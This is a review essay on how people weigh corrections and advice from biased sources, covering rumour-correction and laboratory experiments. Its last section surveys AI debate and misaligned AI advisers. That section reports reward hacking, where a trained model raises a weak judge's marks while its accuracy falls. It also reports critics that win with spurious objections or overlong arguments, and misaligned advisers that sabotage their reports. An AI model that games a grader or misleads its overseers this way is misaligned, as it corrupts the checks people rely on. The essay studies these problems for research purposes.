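In the summer of 2009 Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice-president in 2008, wrote that under President Obama's health reform a "death panel" of officials would decide whether people like her elderly parents deserved care. In fact, the plan would have paid doctors to discuss end-of-life care with patients who wanted to. In July 2010, four months after the reform became law, a third of Americans still believed the rumour and about a fifth were unsure.

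Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, cites Calvert's model as a reason to expect that a Republican's denial of the rumour would be the most convincing. In May 2010 he ran an online experiment with 1,701 American adults, who read one of four news articles or none. The first article contained only the rumour. The second added a correction from nonpartisan groups, including the American Medical Association. The other two kept the rumour and the correction and added a further denial, one from a Democratic congressman, Earl Blumenauer, and the other from a Republican senator, John Isakson.

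Berinsky then asked whether the law required elderly patients to meet officials to discuss options including euthanasia. The table covers the 876 people who passed two checks that they were reading carefully. The overall figures are from Cooperman's *How to Handle Rumors*, and those by party are from Berinsky's *Appendices for Rumors and Health Care Reform*.

| Article | Rejected the rumour | Not sure | Democrats who rejected it | Republicans who rejected it |
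|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 31% | 68% | 50% |
| Rumour only | 46% | 36% | 67% | 25% |
| Rumour and nonpartisan correction | 60% | 26% | 68% | 39% |
| The same, plus a Democrat's denial | 60% | 24% | 78% | 49% |
| The same, plus a Republican's denial | 69% | 16% | 85% | 61% |

Adding the Republican's denial to the nonpartisan correction raised the share of people who rejected the rumour by 9 percentage points, while adding the Democrat's denial did not change it. The gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have been unsure, not from people who would have believed the rumour, since about 15 per cent accepted it after reading the Republican's denial, compared with 14 per cent after the nonpartisan correction alone.

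The Republican's advantage over the Democrat could be due to chance, and his advantage over the nonpartisan correction falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the full sample, which includes people who skimmed the articles, all three corrections raised the rejection rate by about 10 points compared with the rumour alone and did not differ significantly from one another.

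Republican readers may have believed the Republican because he was on their side, as the ally principle would suggest, and not because he was speaking against his party's interest. Loyalty cannot explain the result among Democrats, since he was their opponent, yet 85 per cent of them rejected the rumour after his denial, compared with 78 per cent after the Democrat's. The Democratic readers therefore provide the better test of whether surprise or loyalty made him persuasive, but the gap among them could be due to chance, while the gap among Republicans is statistically significant.

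Isakson was not a perfect example of a surprising source either. The article mentioned that he had sponsored a similar proposal in the previous Congress, so a suspicious reader could have thought he was defending his own idea.

The source seemed to affect opinions of the law too. Among careful readers, 48 per cent supported it after the Republican's denial and 37 per cent after the Democrat's. In the full sample the gap was only 3 points and could be due to chance.

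### A week later

Berinsky questioned 699 of the careful readers again about a week after the experiment. The Republican's denial was still the most effective correction, but the share of its readers who rejected the rumour had fallen by about 10 points and was no longer distinguishable from the share among people who had read nothing. When asked separately whether the law created death panels, 58 per cent of people in each of the three correction groups rejected the rumour, compared with 56 per cent of those who had read nothing. People who had read only the rumour hardly changed their answers over the week.

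To explain this, Berinsky draws on psychological research into fluency, the ease with which people process a claim. Familiar claims are easier to process, and people may take that ease as a sign of truth. Any correction that repeats a rumour also makes it more familiar. He cites an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which people read a leaflet that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. They remembered it almost perfectly at first, but half an hour later they mistook myths for facts more often than facts for myths.

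Berinsky tested the effect of repetition in October 2010, with 1,000 new participants. After reading the rumour, some had to identify who had made two statements that repeated it, while others answered only an unrelated question. Without a correction, 42 per cent of those who saw the rumour again rejected it, compared with 54 per cent of the others. When the article included the Republican's correction, the figures were 58 and 62 per cent. The first gap is only marginally significant and the second could be due to chance, so the experiment suggests but does not prove that repetition can strengthen a rumour.

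Berinsky's results conflict on whether a correction should mention the rumour at all. In October, 60 per cent of those who read an article with both the rumour and the Republican correction rejected the rumour, compared with 54 per cent of those who read an article with only the correction. In a July experiment, these figures were 47 and 56 per cent, and the 47 per cent was no higher than the rate in a group that had read nothing.

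### Later corrections from unlikely sources

Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, ran a better-controlled test. Berinsky had used real quotations, so his Democrat and his Republican did not say quite the same thing, although participants in a later check judged their denials equally strong. Benegal and Scruggs kept the correction almost identical and changed mainly who gave it. Their 1,338 participants read an article in which a Republican politician cast doubt on climate science. For some, the article then gave the scientific consensus, attributed to scientists, Democrats or other Republicans.

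Benegal and Scruggs summarise the results in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018). Republicans and independents were most likely to accept the science when they heard it from a Republican. Democrats also agreed with it more when it came from a Republican than from a Democrat, which again suggests a cause other than party loyalty. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that such statements persuade because they are rare and can harm those who make them. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who called for action on climate change, lost his party's primary in 2010.

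The largest recent test concerns election fraud. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 3,772 Americans in the autumn of 2022. One group read about Republican judges and officials who had accepted Joe Biden's victory over Donald Trump in 2020. Another read a government agency's factual articles about how elections are kept secure, with a warning about false claims. A control group read about unrelated subjects. In the control group, 72 per cent said that Biden was the rightful winner, compared with 76 per cent of those who read about the judges and officials and 75 per cent of those who read about security. Among Republican participants, the figures were 32.5 per cent in the control group, 44 per cent for those who read about the judges and officials, and 38.5 per cent for those who read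 about security.

In Brazil, where Jair Bolsonaro had also cast doubt on an election he lost, Carey and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 2,949 people. About 57 per cent of those who read unrelated articles were confident in the 2022 result. The figure was 64 per cent among those who read that Bolsonaro's allies, including his son, had accepted it, and 63 per cent among those who read about election security. But only the articles about security changed people's beliefs about how common fraud was.

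These experiments show that a source speaking against his own side can change minds on a bitterly disputed question, but not how much the surprise contributed. Nobody read the same statements from Biden's supporters or Bolsonaro's opponents, and the articles also contained facts that might have persuaded people regardless of who reported them.

As in Berinsky's experiments, the effects were harder to detect later. When Carey and colleagues questioned the Americans again in December and January, they could no longer detect most effects of the articles about Republicans, though they could still detect some effects of the articles about security. But the later samples were smaller, and the later estimates did not differ measurably from the first ones, so the effects may have lasted undetected.

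The success of the security articles fits the theory, since people who can read the evidence themselves need a surprising source less. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) also reports lasting gains from accurate information. The security articles are also relevant to the worry about repeating rumours, because each printed a rumour next to the facts. In a further experiment by Carey and colleagues, similar articles reduced the share of Americans who believed false statements about elections from 19.5 per cent to about 11 or 12 per cent.

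Other experiments have found that the source of a correction makes little difference. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) tested corrections about COVID-19, climate change and vaccines, and found that partisan sources had limited effects. *Source Matters?* (Wang and Feldman, 2025), an experiment on Twitter posts, found that most people paid little attention to who had made a correction. Corrections from the reader's own side worked no better than others, while those from the opposing side worked less well. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) found, in an experiment with 216 people, that even partisan fact-checkers could correct false beliefs without making them stronger.

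The best-supported finding is that a correction from an unlikely source usually works at first. There is weaker evidence that it works better than the same correction from someone else. Benegal and Scruggs found such an advantage, and so did Berinsky, though his result was uncertain. The advantage may depend on readers noticing who is speaking. It is also unclear how long the effect of these corrections lasts. *Correcting campaign misinformation*, a study of the 2017 British election, found that the effects of fact-checking were short-term too, so corrections from unlikely sources are not the only ones that fade.

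None of these experiments shows that people make better decisions by trusting surprising sources. The researchers always chose cases where the unlikely source was right, so a participant could have done well by believing every politician who broke with his party. A better test would include politicians who break with their party and are wrong.

### How often voters hear a surprise

Outside experiments, voters rarely hear a source speak against its own side. Berinsky examined 52 television news stories that mentioned death panels and found that only 10 per cent included a correction from a Republican, while 30 per cent included one from a Democrat. Knight and Chiang give estimates for 16 large newspapers in 2000, and 13 of these endorsed the candidate they were more likely to endorse according to the model.

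Such statements are bound to be somewhat rare, because a politician who often contradicted his party would no longer surprise anyone. Carey and colleagues add that he may lose standing with his own side by speaking out. Calvert's decision-maker knows her adviser's bias and does not revise her view of it when he surprises her. But a voter might conclude that a Republican who defends Biden's victory was never a committed Republican, and so give his statement less weight.

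The experiments also provide little evidence about whether voters would look for such sources, because the researchers decided what each participant read. Newspaper readers choose their own source, but usually long before they know whom it will endorse, and they mostly pick one that shares their politics. These loyal readers will see a surprising endorsement only if their own paper breaks with its usual side.

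## Experiments on how people choose and use biased sources

Studies of real voters can't show whether people chose the right newspaper, because nobody knows how often each paper endorses the wrong candidate. In a laboratory, researchers can set each source's error rates and tell participants those rates. The researchers can then calculate which source is best and see whether participants choose it.

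Montanari and Nunnari ran an online experiment in 2017 with 201 US participants. A computer drew a ball from a jar of ten, and the participant could win a dollar by guessing its colour. Most of the balls were blue, so blue was the default guess. Before guessing, each participant had to consult either a blue expert or a red one. Some experts of each kind knew the ball's colour and reported it truthfully, while the rest always named their own colour. This made the blue expert a conformist, biased towards the default guess, and the red expert a contrarian, biased against it.

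Each participant played five rounds of one of four versions of the task. The jar held either six or eight blue balls. Either half the experts of each kind were informed, or 70 per cent of the red experts and 30 per cent of the blue experts were.

| Blue balls | Informed experts | Best accuracy with blue expert | Best accuracy with red expert | Choices of the better expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | Half of each | 80% | 70% | 66% |
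| 8 of 10 | Half of each | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% of blue, 70% of red | 72% | 82% | 76% |
| 8 of 10 | 30% of blue, 70% of red | 86% | 80% | 24% |

Most participants chose the better expert in the first three versions, but three quarters of choices were wrong in the last. In that version, out of 100 draws, the red expert says "red" for all 20 red balls and also for 24 of the 80 blue ones. Blue is still the better guess when he says "red", so his advice can never improve a participant's guess. The blue expert identifies only 6 of the 20 red balls, but a participant who listens to him gets those 6 right instead of wrong.

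Changing the number of blue balls made almost no difference to whom people consulted. They seem to have considered which expert was informed more often and ignored how likely each colour was initially, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. Some may also have wanted certainty. When the red expert says "blue", he must be right, and in the last version this happens on 56 per cent of draws, while the blue expert gives a conclusive answer on only 6 per cent. But the red expert's conclusive answers only confirm what the participant would have guessed anyway.

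The stakes were low. In the last version, choosing the wrong expert reduced the chance of winning the dollar by 6 percentage points, which cost 6 cents on average. Carelessness could explain some mistakes, but not why three quarters of choices went to the same wrong expert.

### What participants did with the advice

The table shows how often participants followed each kind of message.

| Message | Best guess | Followed the expert |
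|---|---|---|
| Either expert says "blue" | Blue | 97% |
| Blue expert says "red" | Red | 83% |
| Red expert says "red", six blue balls | Red | 70% |
| Red expert says "red", eight blue balls | Blue | 62% |

A blue expert says "red" only when he is informed, so his "red" proves that the ball is red. Participants still guessed blue 17 per cent of the time after hearing it. Yet when there were eight blue balls, they usually followed the red expert's "red", which they should have ignored. Montanari and Nunnari conclude that when an expert contradicts people's prior, people are too sceptical if the expert is biased towards that prior and too trusting if the expert is biased against it.

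The evidence for excessive trust comes from the jar with eight blue balls. After the red expert said "red", the chance of a blue ball was still 67 or 55 per cent, depending on how many red experts were informed. Participants' average estimates were 51 and 36 per cent, respectively. With six blue balls, their average estimates were close to correct, and they followed the red expert less often than they should have.

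This excessive scepticism makes surprising advice less useful. The blue expert is worth consulting only because he sometimes says "red", so someone who ignores one in six of these warnings loses a sixth of the benefit.

The loss can be greater when the surprise is strong evidence but not proof. For example, a "reject" from the enthusiast described earlier should lower the decision-maker's belief that a proposal is good from 75 to 27 per cent. In three of the four versions, participants who heard the blue expert say "red" moved, on average, 70 to 80 per cent as far as they should have. A decision-maker who moved 80 per cent as far would stop at 37 per cent and still reject the proposal. In the version with six blue balls and few informed blue experts, participants moved only half as far as they should have. A decision-maker who did the same would stop at 51 per cent and adopt the proposal,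 so she would gain nothing from consulting the enthusiast.

Participants varied widely around these averages. In three of the four versions, at least half of the answers correctly put the chance of a blue ball at zero after the blue expert said "red", so a minority accounted for most of the error. Participants also chose their own expert, and those who picked the blue one may have reasoned differently from the others.

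### Sources that make false reports and sources that stay silent

Montanari and Nunnari's uninformed experts give false reports, which economists call bias by commission. A source biased by omission never reports anything false but is more likely to stay silent about facts that don't suit it. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel's *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (2018) compared the two kinds of bias in an experiment with 344 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

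Suppose 15 of the 20 balls in an urn are green and the rest are orange. A green-leaning source with bias by commission always reports green balls correctly but calls 30 per cent of orange balls green, so it is wrong on 7.5 per cent of draws. An orange-leaning source makes the same mistake with green balls, which are three times as common, so it is wrong on 22.5 per cent. The green-leaning source is better, in line with Calvert's argument.

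With bias by omission, a green-leaning source identifies 70 per cent of green balls but only 30 per cent of orange ones, and an orange-leaning source does the reverse. Green is still the best guess when either source is silent, so the participant guesses wrong only when the source fails to identify an orange ball. This happens on 17.5 per cent of draws with the green-leaning source and 7.5 per cent with the orange-leaning one. The orange-leaning source, which is biased against her default guess of green, is now better, as in Evans and Reiche's setting, where an adviser can hide evidence but not fake it.

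Each participant made six choices of each kind, with no feedback between choices and $10 at stake on one guess. Participants chose the better source 64 per cent of the time when sources made false reports, which is close to Montanari and Nunnari's figures for equally informed experts. When sources stayed silent, participants chose the better one only 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. They were right 89 per cent of the time when both sources leaned the same way and one was plainly more accurate, so they had understood the instructions.

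Most of the mistakes followed a pattern. Charness and colleagues identified four rules and, allowing for occasional slips, estimate that 81 per cent of participants used one of them and that the rest chose at random.

| Rule for choosing a source | When sources make false reports | When sources stay silent | Share of those using a rule | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The more informative one | Right | Right | 37% | 91% |
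| The one that leans towards the prior | Right | Wrong | 34% | 43–48% |
| The one that leans against the prior | Wrong | Right | 17% | 43–48% |
| The one most likely to give a certain answer | Wrong | Wrong | 12% | 19% |

The last column uses a simpler classification, which counts anyone as fitting a rule if they broke it no more than twice in 12 choices. By that standard, 70 per cent of participants fitted one of the rules, compared with 8 per cent of simulated people choosing at random.

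Someone who always picks a like-minded source will choose correctly whenever equally reliable sources make false reports. The people who chose the blue expert in Montanari and Nunnari's first two versions may therefore have done so only because he was like-minded, without understanding why he was better.

Charness and colleagues also paid participants to write advice for others, which shows how they reasoned. Those who preferred like-minded sources recommended the source that was most accurate about the more common colour, because the ball was probably that colour, but they overlooked that they would have guessed that colour anyway. Those who preferred opposing sources recommended the source most likely to identify the rarer colour. This works when biased sources withhold information, but when they make false reports, the source that always identifies the rarer colour also reports it falsely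 most often.

People in real life may prefer like-minded sources because they dislike being contradicted or distrust the other side. Neither motive can explain the choices in this experiment, because the colours meant nothing, the prior kept changing and everyone knew each source's error rates. Participants of all types, including those who chose like-minded sources, gave evidence against their prior too much weight relative to evidence that supported it. The scepticism that Montanari and Nunnari found may therefore not extend to every task of this kind.

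### An adviser who repeats himself or changes his mind

Outside these experiments, a decision-maker may not know which way her adviser leans. *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts* (Chung and Harbaugh, 2019) tested a game in which an expert, like a salesperson, recommends one of two products to a customer who can also buy nothing. Customers partly discounted a recommendation for the product they knew the expert preferred to sell. When customers were unsure of the expert's bias, unbiased experts recommended the other product to be more persuasive.

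An adviser who speaks repeatedly also has to seem both competent and impartial. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) develops a theory of this problem and reports a laboratory experiment with 262 participants recruited at Waseda University in Japan. A pot contains either three blue balls and two red ones or the reverse, and stays the same for 10 or 20 rounds. In each round, the adviser privately draws three balls, putting each one back, and names a colour. The guesser then chooses the colour she thinks is in the majority. The adviser may want her to be right, or may want her to choose a particular colour regardless, and in most versions she doesn't know which.

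In this theory, a biased adviser never changes his advice, so the longer an adviser repeats the same advice, the more likely he is to be biased. A change suggests that he is impartial, but also that his evidence is nearly balanced. If he has switched to "red" because he has now seen one more red ball than blue, the chance that the pot is red is only 60 per cent. A guesser whose own draws include two more blue balls than red should overrule him. But a guesser with no information of her own should always follow his advice, because even weak advice is more likely to be right than wrong.

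In the laboratory, guessers with no information of their own followed only about 75 per cent of the hints from human advisers who might be biased. Kamijo and colleagues estimate that a change of advice cut the odds of a guesser following it by more than half, and that each further repetition cut them by about a fifth. When guessers knew that the adviser was impartial, repetition no longer made them less likely to follow the advice, but changes still did.

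Some of this distrust of changes may have been sensible. About 90 per cent of the hints from impartial human advisers matched the more common colour in the latest three balls, as if the earlier draws didn't count, compared with 63 per cent of the hints from computer advisers, which weighed all the evidence. The more common colour in three balls matches the pot's colour 65 per cent of the time. If an impartial adviser who looks only at the latest three says "red" three times and then "blue", there is still a 77 per cent chance that the pot is red, so the guesser should ignore the change. Kamijo and colleagues point out that advisers' focus on the latest balls cannot justify the distrust of repetition, since a run of identical hints from such an adviser is good evidence.

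Guessers who drew one ball of their own in each round were no less accurate overall and were better at rejecting wrong hints. Guessers also followed computer advisers more often than human ones, by about 15 percentage points when the advisers were biased. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to suspect computers of hidden motives. But the comparison is imperfect because games with computers lasted 20 rounds and games with possibly biased humans lasted 10. A change of advice from a possibly biased computer also put guessers off almost as much as one from a human.

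### What would help

A statistical aid could address both errors, in choosing a source and in using its advice. Montanari and Nunnari used the actual draws to calculate that participants would have guessed right 8 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the version, if they had chosen the better expert and reasoned correctly. The calculation assumes that people would always accept the aid's answer. In Kamijo and colleagues' experiment, guessers did not always follow advice even from computers they knew to be impartial.

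Choosing the better source for people may be enough to help them, even if they interpret it themselves. Charness and colleagues also assigned sources to 158 of their participants and had them make guesses. From these guesses, they estimate that if people had always had the better source, those who preferred like-minded sources would have achieved 77 per cent of the possible gain instead of 41 per cent. Those who sought certainty would have achieved 94 per cent instead of 21 per cent.

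A decision-maker choosing a source for herself could use the same rule for both kinds of bias by comparing how often each source would leave her with the wrong answer. In the version of Montanari and Nunnari's task that most people got wrong, following the red expert would mislead her on 24 per cent of draws and following the blue expert on 14 per cent. Neither experiment gave participants this rule, so it is unknown whether they would have used it correctly. Outside the laboratory, she would also need separate records of how often each adviser endorses bad proposals and how often he rejects good ones, because a single reliability score would encourage the mistake the participants made.

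Telling people about bias may help them interpret what they see. Calford and Chakraborty (2025), in *The value of and demand for diverse news sources*, asked participants to estimate the average of seven random numbers between 1 and 100 after seeing three of them. If the three are 10, 20 and 30, the best estimate is about 37, because the other four should average about 50. Nearly three quarters of participants gave estimates with no consistent bias, even when the numbers they saw were all low or all high. However, these samples were skewed by chance rather than selected to mislead.

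In other rounds of the same experiment, participants could buy a mix of high and low numbers or three of the same kind. Calford and Chakraborty report in the 2022 version of the paper that about 95 per cent chose a mix when it cost no more. When the experimenters announced that they would average whatever numbers a participant bought, demand for mixed numbers rose, by more than half at intermediate prices. So people can adapt their choice of sources to a crude rule for combining them, at least when they can easily see how the rule goes wrong.

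Calford told ANU Reporter (2025) that earlier studies found people worse at handling bias because participants were not explicitly told about it. That cannot explain the mistakes in the experiments by Montanari and Nunnari and by Charness and colleagues, since participants in both were given the exact error rates. Calford also proposes an index that would rate news outlets from 0 to 100 by political leaning. Readers could use it to see which way to correct a report, but they would need to know more than an outlet's leaning to work out which outlet to consult.

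The case for training is weaker. In Charness and colleagues' experiment, 52 per cent of those who scored in the top quarter on reasoning tests chose sources by the best rule, compared with 13 per cent in the bottom quarter. That doesn't show that the skill can be taught, and they leave training for future experiments. In Montanari and Nunnari's study, brief instruction and practice did not prevent mistakes. The instructions included a quiz question about what it means when a blue expert says "red", and then explained that the ball must be red. Participants also learned the true colour after every round. In the version where most chose the wrong expert, 26 per cent chose the right one in the first round and 28 per cent in the fifth.

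## AI advisers set against each other, and AI advisers whose goals are uncertain

Participants in most of those experiments knew how often each source was wrong. Someone who asks an AI system for advice usually doesn't know how often it is wrong, and the system may know far more about the subject than she does. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way for her to judge its answers. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which answer is right. Each debating system earns a reward only if it wins. The researchers hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one.

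*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a theoretical result that came with the proposal. If both debaters argue perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can get the right answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an extremely long time. Real debaters and judges are far from perfect, so only experiments can show how much debate helps in practice.

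### Debate in recent tests

The latest results are encouraging for human judges and mixed for AI ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Each judge first chose between two statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for one statement each, and the judge chose again. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the subject.

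Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent. Other people heard from a single copy of the model, which defended the false statement about half the time, and their accuracy went from 51 to 49 per cent. The two groups had only about 90 and 80 people, so the gap between their final scores could be due to chance. When the researchers put judges into small groups and counted their votes, accuracy rose from 43 to 63 per cent, and discussion after the debate did not raise it further.

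| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B are statistically clear. The results for people and AI judges are not directly comparable, because most of the AI judges could already answer most of the questions correctly before the debate. A debate therefore had more chances to mislead those judges than to correct them.

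In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined how judges that benefit from debate differ from those that don't. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the debate version, a critic also read the solution, decided whether it agreed, and argued for its own view. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 for three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference for the other two.

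The judge benefited when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues stress that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect. Because this critic was free to agree, the result supports getting a competent second opinion more than it supports using an adviser who must disagree.

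Debate may be more useful for training models than for answering single questions. Developers often train a model by having another AI system grade its answers, but the model can then learn to give answers that score well instead of correct ones, which is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, even as its marks kept rising.

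When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed 45 per cent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues think the lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak. When the right answers are unknown, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic's reward grew with the number of the judge's votes against the solution. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution, but after training both kinds behaved in the same adversarial way. A critic rewarded instead for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether for or against the solution, learned only slowly. Dewatripont and Tirole also found a neutral investigator harder to motivate than an advocate, but the cause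 here seems different. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to sway, or its verdicts too erratic, for the critic to learn from its votes.

The training succeeded only after they limited the length of the critiques. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit a judge's weaknesses unless something restrains them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both experiments used maths, and it is not yet known whether the benefit extends to questions without a checkable answer.

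The results of earlier tests of debate depended heavily on what the judge could see. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, the debaters had read a passage that the judges had not, and the judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single persuader. According to Elasky and colleagues, this advantage weakens when the judges can read the passage too, so some of it came from bringing out evidence rather than from better reasoning about it. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues had weak models judge stronger ones on subjects including maths, coding and logic, and found that debate had smaller gains over a single persuader.

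*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in these comparisons the single persuader had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A real AI adviser that is usually right would be harder for debate to beat.

### Advisers with competing interests

Debaters are rewarded only for winning, but a commercial AI adviser may serve a company that gains from what the user does next. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) show that several such advisers can together be as useful as one perfectly aligned adviser, even if none is close to aligned.

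Their condition is that some mixture of the advisers' goals matches the user's. Let u(a, y) be her payoff from action a in state y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the payoff of adviser i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c

is never more than ε away from u. If so, her expected payoff in every equilibrium is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her, provided that such an adviser could have told her the best action. She does not need to know the weights.

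Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers belong to drug companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of patients need drug A and 40 per cent need drug B, and the doctor can't tell which a patient needs. The right drug is worth 1 to her and to both advisers, and each adviser gains another 2 whenever she prescribes its company's drug. Each adviser therefore does best when every patient gets its company's drug. But the advisers' average payoff is the patient's benefit plus 1, whichever drug she chooses, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

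| What the doctor learns | Patients given A | Patients given the right drug | Payoff to A's adviser | Payoff to B's adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 60% | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| What B's adviser would like her to know | 20% | 60% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Everything | 60% | 100% | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Of every 100 patients, 40 need B and 60 need A. If only B's adviser speaks, it does best by recommending B for all 40 who need B and for 40 of the 60 who need A. Half of its recommendations of B are then right, which is just enough for her to follow them. She is right about 60 patients, the same as without advice. But A's adviser would raise its payoff from 1.0 to 2.2 by telling her everything.

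The same reasoning rules out any other outcome in which she makes mistakes. The two advisers' payoffs add up to 4 if she always chooses the right drug and to less than 4 otherwise, so at least one adviser would gain by revealing everything. Milgrom and Roberts's argument about opposing parties in court has the same logic.

The result depends on each company committing in advance to how its model will respond, as it does when it releases a model, and on the doctor knowing from experience how informative the responses are. If the advisers could choose what to say in each case and she couldn't check it, each would recommend its own drug for everyone and she would learn nothing.

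The companies' interests must also conflict on every point that matters. Suppose some patients need no drug, and neither company earns anything from them. Both advisers then have a reason to hide that these patients need no drug, and no mixture of the advisers' goals matches the doctor's exactly. If the gain from a prescription is 0.2, the smallest ε is 0.05, and the theorem still guarantees that the doctor loses at most 0.1. If the gain is 2, the guarantee is useless because it allows a loss as large as the whole benefit of the right treatment.

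Collina and colleagues tested whether such mixtures exist. They wrote 100 variations of a prompt asking a model to rate films, and compared the results with average human ratings. The best weighted mixture had a squared error about 70 to 75 per cent smaller than that of the best single version. A simple average was worse than the best single version, so the weights mattered. In a similar test with 1,000 ethical scenarios, the best mixture roughly halved the error, but the same model, given another prompt, stood in for the human user. They also simulated a version of the competition in which the user tests all the advisers and then uses only the best one. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted.

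These tests support the idea that a mixture of varied models can come closer to a user's goals than any single model does. They do not show that companies would respond to competition by making their models more open. If all the models are biased in the same direction, every mixture of them is too.

### One adviser that may be misaligned

A user who has only one AI adviser may not know whether its goals differ from hers, or how. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, work out how she should use its advice if it reports honestly with a known probability α and could otherwise say anything. They look for the rule with the best guaranteed result, so they assume a misaligned adviser does as much harm as it can.

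The best rule is to take moderate reports at face value and cut extreme ones back to a limit. For example, suppose the mayor must decide what share of a reserve fund to spend on preparing for a flood. She wants to spend all of it if a flood is coming and none if not. Her loss is the squared distance from the right share, so she should spend a share equal to the chance of a flood. She starts at 50 per cent, and an AI adviser's honest estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Dworczak and Smolin's equations then give these limits:

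| Chance that the adviser is aligned | Estimates she takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the adviser is 90 per cent likely to be aligned and reports a 95 per cent chance of a flood, the decision-maker should act as if the chance were 76 per cent, because a misaligned adviser does the most damage by reporting a high chance when the true chance is low. Honest estimates above 76 per cent average 88 per cent. A misaligned adviser would send reports in that range when its true estimates averaged 25 per cent, and these false reports would make up nearly a fifth of all reports above 76 per cent. The average true estimate behind all these reports is therefore 76 per cent.

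Under this rule, her expected loss is at most about 0.20. It could reach 0.23 if she believed every report, and it would be 0.25 if she ignored them all.

When she has only two options and no information of her own, she should usually either always follow the adviser or ignore it. Suppose she is again deciding whether to build the flood barrier whose net benefit follows a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 1 million. Across all possible cases, good barriers add 1.083 million to the average net benefit and bad ones subtract 0.083 million. She should follow the adviser only if α is above 1.083/(1.083 + 0.083), or 93 per cent. Otherwise she should build regardless of its advice, because a misaligned adviser would block too many good barriers.

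With two possible states, the decision-maker can be sure of gaining from the adviser only if it is more likely than not to be aligned. With more states, the threshold can be much lower, as low as one in ten with ten states, because a misaligned adviser finds it harder to make the honest reports uninformative.

This rule is cautious by design. A system with a mild or accidental bias would do less harm than the model assumes, so the user may reject good advice. She also has to know α, and the theory doesn't include a method for estimating it.

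### When the direction of the bias is unknown

Calvert's decision-maker, who knows which way her adviser is biased, pays most attention to a surprise. Dworczak and Smolin's advice seems to contradict this, but their user doesn't know the direction of the bias, so an extreme report might be either important news or sabotage.

Uncertainty about an AI adviser's bias can make its advice useless. In Calvert's argument, a "reject" from the enthusiast lowered the decision-maker's belief from 0.75 to 0.27 and changed her decision. If an AI adviser is equally likely to be an enthusiast or a sceptic, its "reject" lowers her belief only to 0.59, so she adopts the proposal anyway. Its "reject" could change her decision only if she were at least 77 per cent sure it was an enthusiast. This is an inference from Calvert's economics, and none of the AI studies tests it directly.

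The experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues described earlier shows how language models behave when the bias is known. Four of the eight models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) can reason at length before they answer, and the other four are older models without this ability. The table gives averages for seven of the models on a scale where 1 is full disclosure. It again leaves out the model that often broke the required format.

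| Model's bias | Predicted informativeness | Observed informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
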